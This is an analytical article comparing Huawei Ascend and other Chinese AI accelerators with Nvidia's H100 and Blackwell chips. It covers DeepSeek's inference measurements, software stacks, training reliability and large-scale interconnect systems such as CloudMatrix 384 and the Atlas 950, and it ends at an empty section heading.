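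Alibaba and Baidu compete with Cambricon for customers as well as supplies. Asked about this in April 2026, Cambricon's chairman, Chen Tianshi, said that internet companies design chips mainly around their own businesses, while Cambricon's are general-purpose, according to 聯合新聞網's *阿里等自研晶片成威脅*. But Alibaba has 650 outside customers, which weakens his argument.

Bernstein, an investment research firm, expects Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market to fall from about 40% in 2025 to 8% in 2026, and Huawei's to rise from about 40% to 50%, according to Global Times' *Chinese company unveils new-generation AI chip* (2026). That would leave about 42% for everyone else, up from 20% in 2025. Bernstein's 2025 figures are doubtful, because IDC, which counts cards, puts Nvidia at 55% of that year's market and Huawei at only 20%. The difference wouldn't be explained by Bernstein measuring revenue, since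 Nvidia's higher prices should raise its share. But if Bernstein is right about the direction, the smaller Chinese designers will gain more from Nvidia's decline in 2026 than Huawei will.

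## How much of the gap appears in real inference and training?

Companies replacing Nvidia's chips with Chinese ones need to know how many tokens the new chips will produce with a real model, and they can't get that from a specification sheet. Public measurements are scarce. Most come from companies that make the chips or depend on them, and very few compare an Nvidia chip with a Chinese one on the same task.

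The best figures come from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, which published data from its own service in December 2026. In that data, Huawei's Ascend 950DT has between a third and two fifths of the throughput of a chip that is almost certainly from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. On paper, the 950DT has about a fifth of the arithmetic speed of a Blackwell B200 and half its memory bandwidth. There is less evidence on training, and it is less favourable to Huawei.

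### Does the 910C reach 60% of an H100?

For the older Ascend 910C, the usual figure is 60% of an H100's inference speed. It dates from early 2025, when Tom's Hardware's *Huawei adds DeepSeek-optimized inference support for its Ascend AI GPUs* quoted a post on X by Yuchen Jin, whom it described as an industry figure. Jin attributed the 60% to "developers experience" and added that hand-written kernels, the small programs that run on the chip, would do better. The quoted post doesn't include the model, number format, batch size or any description of a test.

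A second article, Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% Nvidia H100 inference performance*, credited the figure to DeepSeek's researchers, called Jin "DeepSeek's", and mentioned testing by DeepSeek without giving details. Unless DeepSeek ran a test that nobody has described, the 60% is one person's summary of developers' impressions.

"60% as fast" is also a different claim from "the H100 is 60% better". If the 910C is 60% as fast, the H100 is 1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67 times as fast, or 67% better. If the H100 is 60% better, the 910C reaches 62.5% of its speed. The two claims are close here, but the difference between them grows as the slower chip's relative speed falls. If a chip has 42% of a rival's speed, the rival is 138% faster.

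The 60% figure is at least plausible. The 910C has 38% or 76% of the H100's peak compute, depending on the number format, and nearly the same memory bandwidth. Real inference speed depends on both compute and memory bandwidth.

Huawei later published its own measurements from CloudMatrix, its system of 384 910Cs. Running DeepSeek-R1, each chip processed 6,688 tokens a second in prefill. In decode, it produced 1,943 tokens a second with each user waiting less than 50 milliseconds per token. When Huawei tightened that limit to 15 milliseconds, decode fell to 538 tokens a second. These rates imply that each chip could serve at most about 97 users at once under the 50-millisecond limit and about 8 under the 15-millisecond limit.

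Huawei then divided these speeds by the chip's peak compute and got 4.45 tokens a second per TFLOPS in prefill and 1.29 in decode. It said both beat published results for the H100 and the H800. These figures imply a peak of about 1,500 TFLOPS, the 910C's speed in INT8. An H100 with the same efficiency would process about 8,800 tokens a second in prefill, so Huawei's claim implies that a 910C is at least 76% as fast as the Nvidia chips in those published tests.

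Comparing efficiency per TFLOPS favours the 910C in decode, though, because the chip has 26% more memory bandwidth per TFLOPS than the H100. Huawei also tuned and ran the 910C tests itself but took the Nvidia results from other people's tests. The result is best read as what an expert team can get out of a 910C.

### DeepSeek's production figures

DeepInfer, DeepSeek's inference framework, schedules requests, runs the model and manages memory. DeepSeek first released it on 20 October 2026 with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips*, 2026). On 1 December it released the production code for Huawei's Ascend chips, along with about two hours of data from live traffic. The data came from V4.1 Flash, a mixture-of-experts model, running on the Ascend 950DT.

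According to Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速*, the average request was about 98,000 tokens long, and each user received 138 tokens a second. The table combines several news reports, with the throughput and low-load percentages from CFi.CN's *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026) and the absolute prefill speeds from TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*.

| Measure | Ascend 950DT | Unnamed rival | Ascend compared with rival |
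|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to first token | 277 ms | 205 ms | 35% longer |
| Prefill throughput per card | 26,030 tokens/s | 77,740 tokens/s | 33% |
| Decode throughput per card | – | – | 42% |
| Speed for one user, few users per card | 332 tokens/s | about 353 tokens/s (inferred) | 94% |
| Revenue per card-hour, off-peak prices | 118 yuan | 318 yuan | 37% |

The gap in time to first token is much smaller than the gap in prefill throughput because, in a long conversation, the KV cache already holds the results for nearly all of the prompt. One 950DT would need almost four seconds to process 98,000 tokens from scratch, so a median time to first token of 277 milliseconds would be hard to reach without the cache.

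TecnoAndroid reports that DeepSeek finds 97.2% of tokens in its cache. That leaves about 2,700 tokens of the average prompt to process, which takes roughly 105 milliseconds at the 950DT's throughput and 35 at the rival's. The 70-millisecond difference is very close to the measured 72. The match may be partly luck, since throughput and waiting time aren't the same thing, but it fits the idea that the rest of the delay has little to do with the chips.

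### Which chip is the rival?

DeepSeek didn't name the rival, but analysts and journalists mostly agree that it is a Blackwell chip. Tenny Song of Deutsche Bank called it a Blackwell configuration, according to UDN's *陸國產算力帶動 德銀估：DeepSeek在華為昇騰上毛利率達80%*. UDN's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年* (2026) named the B200, and TecnoAndroid named the GB200, the version that Nvidia pairs with its own CPU in racks.

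The best reason for this reading is DeepInfer's list of supported hardware. Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code for Huawei's Ascend* reported that the software runs on Huawei's Ascend 950 and on Nvidia's "SM100" GPUs, the label Nvidia's programming tools use for the B200 and GB200. If the rival also ran DeepInfer, it was a B200 or a GB200. The difference between them matters little here, since the GB200, the rack version, has only about a tenth more peak compute.

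DeepSeek has an interest in the result because export limits keep it from buying all the Nvidia chips it wants, so it gains if other companies write software for Ascend and improve the platform. Huawei gains more. Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* that Huawei gave DeepSeek close technical support for the release, and that nobody had independently reproduced the figures. Still, the rival chip beats the Ascend in every row of the table, which makes the figures easier to believe than a typical vendor comparison.

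UDN also reported a comparison by Chinese media that put the 950DT slightly ahead of Nvidia's H200 in inference. It compared DeepSeek's figures with results from Nvidia's technical blog, so the two chips ran different software, possibly under quite different conditions. The H200's specified memory bandwidth is 20% higher than the 950DT's, and its specified FP8 speed is almost twice as high. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how the two would perform on the same job.

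### Why the gap shrinks in prefill

A contributor to the Chinese technology site TMTPost read speeds under different loads off charts in DeepSeek's code repository. The resulting article, *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*, compares a gap of about 5.7 times on paper with a measured gap of 2.7 times.

On paper, the B200 is 5.6 times as fast as the 950DT in FP8 (4,500 TFLOPS against 804) and 5.8 times as fast in FP4. But 804 TFLOPS is the speed of the 950's lowest grade, and the FP8 gap falls to 4.4 times with the top grade's 1,034. It isn't clear which grade DeepSeek's machines have, so part of the surprising shrinkage of the gap in practice may come from using the lowest grade's speed.

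The measured 2.7 comes from prefill. As the batch grew from 8,192 to 32,768 tokens per card, the 950DT's throughput rose from 29,900 to 31,900 tokens a second and the B200's from 79,500 to 87,500. The 950DT stayed at 37 to 38% of the B200 throughout. (The live figure was lower, at 33%.)

TMTPost attributes the smaller-than-expected gap in prefill to the B200 not using its full speed. Prefill is mostly arithmetic, so the gap should otherwise stay near the ratio of the chips' rated speeds. DeepSeek's deployment guide recommends spreading the model's experts over only two to eight cards in prefill, and it avoids tensor parallelism, which splits single matrix multiplications across cards, because of the communication it requires. Both choices keep response times short but leave some arithmetic units idle, and a chip with more units can have more of them idle.

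The explanation is reasonable but incomplete. If the B200 were idle because it was waiting for memory, bigger batches should have helped it more than the 950DT, but the ratio hardly changed. The cause is more likely something that doesn't shrink with batch size, such as moving data between cards or the many small steps between matrix multiplications.

### Why the gap widens with more users

In decode, the gap depends heavily on how many users share a card. The first four columns of the next table come from TMTPost's reading of DeepSeek's charts, and the rest are calculated from those four. Dividing throughput by users gives each user's speed, and interpolating between the B200's rows gives the number of users it could serve at the 950DT's speed.

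| Users per card | 950DT, tokens/s | B200, tokens/s | 950DT's share at equal users | 950DT's speed per user | B200 users at that speed | 950DT's share at equal speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 93% | 338 | about 22 | 36% |
| 16 | 4,700 | 5,600 | 84% | 294 | about 50 | 32% |
| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 65% | 213 | about 100 | 32% |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 47% | 131 | about 200 | 32% |
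| 128 | 9,150 | 23,800 | 38% | 71 | over 256 | – |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 36% | 39 | over 256 | – |

With eight users per card, each user gets a token about every 3.0 milliseconds from the 950DT and every 2.8 from the B200. The B200 has twice the memory bandwidth and more than four times the arithmetic speed of the 950DT, so neither can be limiting the B200 at this load. Most of the time probably goes to work that takes about as long on either system, such as exchanging data among the 64 cards that share the model.

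Each additional user adds some arithmetic and another KV cache to read. Going from 128 to 256 users lengthens the wait for each token by 3.9 milliseconds on the B200 and 11.9 on the 950DT, about three times as much. As more users are added, this extra time outweighs the fixed part of the wait, and the 950DT's speed falls towards a third of the B200's.

A threefold gap falls between the twofold gap in memory bandwidth and the four- to sixfold gap in arithmetic. Suppose the B200 spends 70% of the added time reading memory and 30% on arithmetic. If the 950DT takes 2 times as long to read memory and 5.6 times as long to do the arithmetic, its total is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 5.6, or about 3.1 times the B200's. The real split is unknown, and this calculation leaves out the links between cards, but an ordinary mix of memory reads and arithmetic is enough to produce the measured gap.

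At equal speed per user, the 950DT does about a third of the B200's work at every load in the table where the comparison is possible (last column). At eight users per card the 950DT looks 93% as good as the B200, but the B200 could have served about 22 users at the 950DT's speed. TecnoAndroid gives a similar figure, about 30% of a GB200's decode throughput at the same responsiveness. The top row is the least certain because small errors in reading the chart change the result, but no plausible correction would bring it near 93%.

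An operator that promises its users a certain speed would probably need about three 950DTs to replace one B200 in decode. The difference would be much smaller for an operator with too few users to fill a B200.

TMTPost's author matched the 138 tokens a second per user of DeepSeek's service to the charts and estimated that it runs about 64 users per card. At that load, the 950DT reaches 47% of the B200's throughput. DeepSeek hasn't disclosed how many users it runs per card, and the charts assume conversations of about 130,000 tokens, somewhat longer than the live average. The live decode figure of 42% falls between the rows for 64 and 128 users, so the estimate looks about right.

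The speeds in the charts also depend on speculative decoding, in which a small part of DeepSeek's model guesses several tokens ahead and the full model checks all the guesses in one pass. The charts assume three guesses per pass and a 75% acceptance rate. Both chips would be slower on text that is harder to predict.

### Spreading the experts over more cards

Much of the 950DT's performance depends on wide expert parallelism. V4.1 Flash has 384 experts, the sub-networks that specialise in different tokens. Each card holds 48 experts if eight cards share them, but only six if 64 cards do. With 64 cards, each one receives the tokens for its six experts from all 64 cards' users. It then reads fewer weights from memory per pass and uses each weight for more tokens, but the cards exchange more data.

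DeepSeek tested both arrangements and got higher throughput from 64 cards at every load. According to its documentation, the gain stops once memory bandwidth is no longer the limit, because sharing across more cards then only adds communication. A TMTPost article concludes that such software can only recover speed a chip was wasting.

### Revenue is not cost

The 37% in revenue per card-hour lies between the 33% in prefill and the 42% in decode because DeepSeek charges for both input and output tokens. Since the price list is the same, the 950DT's lower revenue only means that it produced fewer tokens, but some reports, including CFi.CN's *国模国芯加速协同 昇腾950DT承接DeepSeek大模型推理* (2026), have misread it as a prominent cost advantage.

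The Ascend 950DT is the better buy only if a card-hour on it costs less than 37% of a card-hour on the rival. Lianhe Zaobao noted that DeepSeek disclosed neither chip prices nor spending on energy and operations. If a 950DT cost half as much as the rival and purchase price were the only cost, it would earn 26% less per yuan spent.

Song estimated that DeepSeek could make a gross margin of about 80% serving V4.1 Flash on the 950DT. He called this an upper benchmark, because DeepSeek may pay less for Huawei's chips than other buyers do. Even if the service is that profitable on Ascend, Nvidia's chips could still cost less per token, though that may not matter to Chinese companies that can't buy them.

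### CUDA and CANN

Developers usually write models in a framework such as PyTorch, and layers of software translate them into instructions for the accelerator. Nvidia's layers are called CUDA. Huawei's equivalent is CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks), which it began to open-source in August 2025.

Kernels do the computing. A kernel for matrix multiplication has to cut the matrices into tiles that fit the chip's fast internal memory, assign the tiles to cores, and have the next tile ready before a core finishes the last. If the chip has no kernel for an operation, the program crashes or falls back on a slower general method. Compilers turn a developer's code into kernels, or combine several operations to avoid memory accesses. Communication libraries (NCCL for Nvidia, HCCL for Huawei) move data between chips.

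A kernel tuned for Nvidia doesn't carry over to Ascend because an Ascend chip has separate matrix and vector cores, each able to run its own code, and the kernel's author has to keep both busy. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) examined a trace of V4 running on the 950DT in SemiAnalysis's *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*. Some of the model's work ran entirely while other work was running, so it added nothing to the total time. Huawei also ran the irregular planning steps on small general-purpose processors inside the accelerator, which avoids sending them to the host computer.

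The most valuable kernels for mixture-of-experts models combine computing with communication. A simple program sends tokens to the experts, waits, computes, waits again, and sends the results back. A fused kernel handles the experts in waves, so some are computing while the tokens for others are still in transit. DeepSeek put the theoretical speedup from its fused kernel at 1.92 times for V4 Flash, which means the simple program would spend almost half its time on communication. CANN has similar fused kernels.

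Software can change a chip's measured speed by far more than the gap between the 950DT and the B200. Shan and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on AMD's MI355X accelerator and saw throughput rise more than a hundredfold in the month after the model's release, as AMD's engineers replaced stopgap code with proper kernels. At first the chip had produced a barely usable one or two tokens a second per user. Over about six weeks, better software also raised the throughput of Nvidia's B200 per unit of power by a factor of about 1.7 at one typical speed. Any measured ratio between two chips therefore depends on the software at the time of the test, which may be more mature for one chip than for the other.

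Shan and colleagues found that only CUDA and CANN had working, optimised support on the day DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. When DeepSeek released V3 and R1 more than a year earlier, only CUDA did. Their evidence for CANN came mostly from Huawei's documentation and trace. They said they planned to run Huawei's chips, the H200 and the B200 through the same benchmark, which would be a better test than any of the comparisons above.

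### What DeepSeek's ports changed

DeepSeek has gradually moved its own low-level software to Ascend. In September 2025 it published kernels for its V3.2-Exp model in both CUDA and TileLang, a programming language that can target several makes of chip, and recommended TileLang for experiments, Tom's Hardware reported. On 30 September 2026 it released Ascend versions of six tools, according to *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026): TileLang itself; kernels for matrix multiplication, attention, selecting the largest values in a list and general tile operations; and DeepEP, which handles communication between experts.

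TileLang may matter most in the long run. A developer writes a kernel once, and each chipmaker supplies a backend that translates it for its own hardware. Developers then have less reason to write in CUDA first and convert later.

TecnoAndroid reports that decode on the 950DT rose from 2,469 to about 6,800 tokens a second per card, a factor of 2.75, while the time per token fell slightly, from 5.0 to 4.7 milliseconds. The article also attributes an earlier rule of thumb, that one Blackwell chip was worth four Ascends, to Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive. Better kernels can't explain all of the improvement, since DeepSeek also went from sharing the experts over 32 cards to 64.

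Huawei's chip design has helped too. Reuters, as quoted by Wccftech, reported that Chinese technology firms planned to use the 950PR more widely because it was more compatible with CUDA and responded faster than earlier Ascends. Reuters cited unnamed people with knowledge of the plans.

Other companies can't reproduce DeepSeek's results from its code release alone. The release leaves out the KV cache system, the division of work between prefill and decode machines, and the balancing of load between servers, according to UDN's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1*. Since the cache avoids about 97% of the prefill work, an operator without an equally good one would have much slower responses and lower revenue per card. The same is true on Nvidia's chips, but operators have more ready-made alternatives there.

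### Serving models without DeepSeek's engineers

In *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, Yu (2026), a university researcher in Shenzhen, described doing the same work. Yu ran two services on a single server with 16 Ascend 910s, chips from the generation before the 950. One used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to grade the answers of twenty other language models, and the other answered questions about images. Both ran on vLLM, a popular open-source inference engine, through its Ascend plug-in.

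Yu had to apply twelve patches to the plug-in before both services worked properly. Several bugs had gone unnoticed because the plug-in's developers had tested only text models in a simpler arrangement. One bug corrupted the model's output without causing a crash. Yu also had to turn off several features that normally raise throughput, including the image service's fused kernels, which combine computing with communication. The image service matched or beat its reference scores on two standard tests.

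Under sustained load the chips sometimes reported memory-addressing faults inside Huawei's compiled kernels, which Yu couldn't debug. Each fault crashed the service, so Yu wrote a program that checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it if necessary. The grading service did best with about four streams of requests at once. At six, requests queued up, total throughput fell, and each stream ran at about a fifth of its earlier speed.

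Yu's study is useful because Yu had no stake in Huawei's success. It can't measure the gap to Nvidia, though, because Yu ran no Nvidia chip for comparison and chose two models that test the weakest parts of the software. Some of the bugs have probably been fixed since July. Yu's results differ greatly from DeepSeek's charts, in which throughput keeps rising up to 256 users per card, but the chips, engine and team were also different.

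A company choosing Ascend can expect results somewhere between Yu's and DeepSeek's, depending on how many good kernel engineers it has. Yu concluded that engineering effort is the largest cost of such a deployment, ahead of the hardware.

Shan and Patel tested the hardware more directly, on a 950PR with 28 matrix cores and 128 GB of memory. They timed chains of memory reads in which each read depends on the result of the one before, so the chip can't do them in parallel. A read took about 134 nanoseconds with up to 18 tasks running at once, 182 with 56 tasks, and 391 with 64. The jump between 56 and 64 fits the chip's 56 vector cores, two for each matrix core, because any further tasks have to wait for a second round. They also worked out which of the chip's two dies each core was on by comparing timings from different cores.

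Kernel developers need this kind of information, which Huawei's customers would otherwise have to get from Huawei. But the speed of single reads doesn't determine how fast a model runs, and the 950PR has much slower memory than the 950DT that DeepSeek's service uses.

### Training

Training is harder to move to a new chip than inference, because a few failed chips can stop a run that uses thousands. If each 16-chip server failed just once a month, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have a failure about every 70 minutes, and the run would usually have to go back to its last saved state each time. In early 2025, Jin called long-term reliability in training a critical weakness of Chinese chips, and the faults Yu saw are the kind that would make long training runs unreliable.

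DeepSeek seems to have run into this. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had tried to train R2, the planned successor to R1, on Ascend chips and couldn't complete a successful run, even with Huawei's engineers on site. DeepSeek then went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Ascend for inference. The account came from unnamed people, but it is consistent with a December 2026 TecnoAndroid report that the company still trained on Nvidia's chips.

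Huawei has trained large models on its own chips, including Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters that its researchers described in 2025. They trained it on about 6,000 Ascend chips and reported using 30% of the chips' peak compute after a long series of optimisations. At 30% of peak, an Ascend 910B does about 113 TFLOPS of useful work, as much as an H100 at 11% of its peak. Pangu is good evidence that Ascend chips can train a large model from start to finish, but weaker evidence that an ordinary customer could do it, because Huawei had the people who designed the chips.

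The Chinese developer Zhipu announced in January 2026 that it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. An image generator is much smaller than a leading language model, so the run needed far fewer chips working together. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* says that this claim still needs checking, as does whether DeepSeek trained V4 on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek said when it released V4 that it had optimised the model for Ascend, which doesn't mean it trained the model there.

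The 950DT hasn't yet changed this. Huawei's Eric Xu said the company was still testing the large 950DT systems intended mainly for training and expected to supply them in volume at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, UDN reported. Cloud customers and DeepSeek were already using the chip commercially for inference.

The gap to Blackwell will probably be wider in training than in inference, where it is threefold. Training, like prefill, relies heavily on arithmetic, and because no user is waiting for an answer, operators can use large batches and come closer to the B200's peak speed. Many developers still train partly in FP16, where the B200 is 4.6 times as fast as the best 950DT. Better links between cards could narrow the gap, and unreliable software could widen it. Song, who was optimistic about Ascend for inference, said that DeepSeek's progress did not change China's dependence on foreign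 chips for large-scale pre-training.

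## Can larger systems make up for weaker chips?

Huawei's main response to its slower chips is to connect more of them. Large models run on many chips at once, and enough slow chips can beat a small group of fast ones on total arithmetic speed, memory and bandwidth. How well the chips work together depends on the scale-up domain, the set of chips connected by a system's fastest links. Huawei calls this set a supernode or SuperPoD.

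CloudMatrix 384, which Huawei introduced in 2025, links 384 Ascend 910C chips. Nvidia's nearest equivalent that year was the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. In FP16, each 910C delivers 0.78 PFLOPS and each Blackwell chip 2.5, so the Huawei system reaches about 300 PFLOPS and Nvidia's reaches 180.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racks | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
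| Peak compute, FP16 | 300 PFLOPS | 180 PFLOPS | 1.7 |
| Memory capacity | 49 TB | 13 TB | 3.7 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,229 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 2.1 |
| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW | 3.9 |
| Power per TFLOPS, FP16 | 1.87 W | 0.81 W | 2.3 |
| Power per TB/s of memory bandwidth | 455 W | 252 W | 1.8 |
| Power per TB of memory | 11.4 kW | 10.5 kW | 1.1 |

The power figures are SemiAnalysis estimates reported in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. One watt per TFLOPS is one picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) per operation, so CloudMatrix uses 1.87 picojoules for each FP16 operation and the NVL72 uses 0.81. In its own article, SemiAnalysis gives slightly larger ratios, with CloudMatrix drawing 4.1 times as much power as the NVL72 and using 2.5 times as much energy per operation. Both versions assume peak speed, which neither system reaches in practice.

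CloudMatrix's lead over the NVL72 in arithmetic depends on the number format, as it does for single chips. In 8-bit formats, CloudMatrix keeps its lead if the model runs well in INT8, which the 910C supports. In FP4, the NVL72 reaches 720 PFLOPS, ahead of CloudMatrix, which has to run the job in INT8 at about 600 PFLOPS. CloudMatrix's lead in memory doesn't depend on the format.

### How the links differ

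Nvidia joins its 72 chips with copper cables inside the rack. Each chip can send 0.9 TB/s to the others and receive as much at the same time. The network is non-blocking, meaning its switches can carry everything the chips send at once. A GB200 sends data to other racks at about 0.05 TB/s, an eighteenth of the rate inside the rack.

CloudMatrix has a non-blocking network for all 384 chips, but each chip sends only about 0.4 TB/s. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, a paper mostly by Huawei engineers, describe how it works:

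1. Eight Ascends share a server with seven switch chips and spread their traffic across all seven.
2. Each of those switch chips has 16 outgoing links to a second layer of switches, which fills four racks of its own.
3. Each second-layer switch chip has 48 ports, one for each of the system's 48 servers, so a message to any other server goes up to the second layer once and comes down once.

A server's outgoing links can carry about 3.1 TB/s, as much as its eight chips can send, so the second layer doesn't become a bottleneck. In the paper's measurements, data moves less than 3% slower between servers than within one, with less than a microsecond of added delay. The 48 ports probably explain the system's size, since 48 servers of eight chips make 384. A bigger non-blocking system would need larger switches or a third layer.

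The 910C's lower link bandwidth per chip is less of a handicap because the chip also does arithmetic more slowly. Relative to its FP16 speed, it has about 1.4 times the link bandwidth of the Nvidia chip.

Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, doesn't connect all its chips equally well. Huawei announced it in September 2025 with up to 8,192 Ascend 950DTs, and Epoch AI says Huawei can't build a non-blocking network of that size. The network is instead hierarchical, with 64 chips in each cabinet, 16 cabinets in each group of 1,024 chips, and a further layer of switches joining eight groups. Neighbouring chips have short, fast connections, while data for a distant chip crosses links shared with many other chips.

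Huawei advertises a link speed of 2 TB/s per chip, which probably counts both directions, so 1 TB/s each way. Its product page for the system it now sells lists up to 1.68 TB/s, or 0.84 TB/s each way. These figures measure how fast a chip can send data into the network, not how fast the data will reach a chip in another cabinet.

Two other figures would help show how prone a system is to congestion: pairwise bandwidth, the rate between two particular chips, and bisection bandwidth, the rate at which one half of the system can send to the other half. In a non-blocking system, bisection bandwidth is half the number of chips times each chip's one-way bandwidth. That is 36 × 0.9, or about 32 TB/s, for the NVL72, and 192 × 0.39, or about 75 TB/s, for CloudMatrix. Huawei has published neither figure for the Atlas 950. ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash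 Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) reports its delays as 200 nanoseconds for a single hop and as little as three microseconds overall, but a network with short delays can still be congested.

The missing figures could matter a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that the links out of each cabinet could carry a quarter of what its 64 chips can send. If every chip in a 1,024-chip system sent equal amounts to all the others, 15/16 of the traffic would have to leave its cabinet, and each chip could send only about 0.22 TB/s, well below CloudMatrix's 0.39 TB/s. The real share may be much higher than a quarter.

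Hierarchies work in other large systems. Google connects up to 9,216 of its own processors in a layout where communication speed also depends on the chips' positions. It uses software to assign work so that chips exchanging a lot of data are close together, and Huawei's customers would have to do the same.

### Which models suit a large system

A mixture-of-experts model splits well across many chips. In DeepSeek-R1, most layers contain 256 experts, and each token uses eight of them. Huawei's engineers ran the model's decode stage on 160 Ascend 910Cs, which have 320 logic dies, with one expert on each die. (The 64 dies beyond the first 256 held a shared expert that every token uses, and spare copies of busy experts.) For each token in each of these layers, the chips do the following:

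1. The die that is handling the token's conversation picks eight experts.
2. It sends each of them the token's current state, 7,168 numbers that take up about 7.5 KB with some overhead.
3. Each expert does its arithmetic and sends back about 14 KB.
4. The original die adds up the results.

Each die reads few weights and uses them for many users' tokens, as in DeepSeek's 64-card arrangement on the 950DT. As long as the number of users grows too, adding dies doesn't increase the number or size of each die's messages, because each token still goes to eight experts.

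Zuo and colleagues timed the two exchanges across 256 Ascend dies with 128 tokens on each. Sending tokens out took 152 microseconds and collecting the results took 149. DeepSeek's equivalent software took 194 and 360 microseconds on Nvidia H800s. DeepSeek-R1 has 58 layers that use these exchanges, so if each exchange had to finish before the next began, they would take about 17 milliseconds per pass on the Ascends and about 32 on the H800s. Saving about 15 milliseconds is substantial for a service that promises each user a token every 50 milliseconds.

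The comparison favored the Ascends, though, because the H800s exchanged data over an ordinary cluster network at no more than 0.05 TB/s. An NVL72 would have had 18 times that bandwidth. The Ascends also used well under half of their own links' capacity. When sending out tokens, each die achieved 71 GB/s with eight dies and 54 GB/s with 256, out of a possible 196 GB/s. The engineers call the decline a scalability bottleneck that they have yet to fix.

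Epoch AI suggests that slower links matter less for this kind of work because, according to Huawei, 96% of the messages are only two bytes long. These messages are too short to carry token data, which takes kilobytes per piece. They are presumably signals that coordinate the transfers, and for them the number of messages a chip can handle per second matters more than its link bandwidth.

A large domain also helps with long conversations. In an ordinary cluster, Zuo and colleagues write, a chip can load a stored KV cache from its own server at about 256 GB/s but from another server at about 25 GB/s. The operator therefore tries to send returning users to the server that holds their cache, even if that server is busy. CloudMatrix pools the memory of its 192 ordinary processors, and any Ascend can read from the pool over the fast links. With 90% of a prompt already in the pool, the wait for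 the first token was 59% shorter than with no cache. Most of that gain comes from caching, which Nvidia's customers also use, but the wait was always longer when CloudMatrix fetched the cache over its ordinary network.

Dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, are harder to spread across many chips. With tensor parallelism, the usual method, each chip computes a partial result for every token in the batch, and the chips must then combine these results after each step. Doubling the number of chips halves the arithmetic each one does, but each still sends about as much data as before.

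Slower transfers between chips can cancel CloudMatrix's advantage in arithmetic speed. This estimate assumes that every chip sends the same amount of data in both systems, that arithmetic runs at peak speed, and that chips don't compute while they transfer. If the NVL72 spends 10% of its time on transfers, CloudMatrix needs 54% of the NVL72's total time for arithmetic and 23% for transfers. That adds up to 77%, which makes CloudMatrix 1.3 times as fast, compared with 1.7 times on arithmetic alone. The two systems tie if the NVL72 spends about 24% of its time on transfers. Above that, the NVL72 is faster, with less than a fifth of the chips. Splitting CloudMatrix among several smaller jobs avoids the problem, but then no single job gets the speed of the whole system.

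A model that fits on one or two chips doesn't need a large domain. Training runs that give each group of chips its own batch of data exchange relatively little between groups, so an ordinary network can often carry that traffic.

Even so, a cloud operator may want a large domain for small jobs because it leaves fewer chips unused. Zuo and colleagues simulated customers' requests based on real usage records, in which the average job needed a block of about ten chips within one domain. A 384-chip system could assign more than 94% of its chips, a modest improvement over a 224-chip system, which could assign less than 91%.

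### What Huawei has delivered

Huawei said in September 2026 that customers had more than 1,000 supernodes of 910C chips, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each has the full 384 chips, they contain more than 384,000 910Cs. That is plausible, since Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips of all types in 2025, but no outside count exists.

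The Atlas 950 is at an earlier stage, and it is smaller than Huawei announced. The system Huawei displayed in July 2026 had 1,024 chips, which is also the largest size on its product page. Huawei still says the design extends to 8,192 chips, but it hasn't shown a system of that size. The full system would fill 160 cabinets, 32 of them for switches, and take up nearly 1,000 square metres, according to TechRadar's *Huawei debuts its Atlas 950 AI SuperPoD at MWC 2026* (2026).

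Global Times' *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (2026) repeated Huawei's claim that the Ascend 950 SuperPoD was in large-scale commercial use. This appears to conflict with Xu's statement, reported by UDN, that supernodes with the 950DT were still in testing. The systems already in commercial use may contain the 950PR, although Huawei's product page lists only the 950DT. DeepSeek's results don't settle how well the larger system works, because the 64 cards that share its model would fit in one Atlas 950 cabinet and so provide little evidence about the slower links between cabinets.

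With 1,024 chips, the Atlas 950 has about 1,830 PFLOPS in FP4, 2.5 times the GB200 NVL72. Nvidia's Rubin version of the NVL72 has 2,520 PFLOPS (72 × 35) in a single rack and doubles link bandwidth to 1.8 TB/s per chip each way. The Atlas 950 still has more memory than the Rubin rack, 98 TB against 21 TB, and 2.6 times the memory bandwidth.

In September 2026 Huawei also announced the Atlas 960E, which will join up to 4,096 of its next-generation chips, which are due in 2027. Huawei claims the whole system will deliver 8 EFLOPS (8,000 PFLOPS) in FP8, about a quarter of the 30 EFLOPS it had planned for the 15,488-chip Atlas 960. TechRadar's *Huawei Ascend 960 SuperPoD aims to surpass Nvidia AI hardware in China* still listed the Atlas 960 on Huawei's roadmap.

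### Optics and failures

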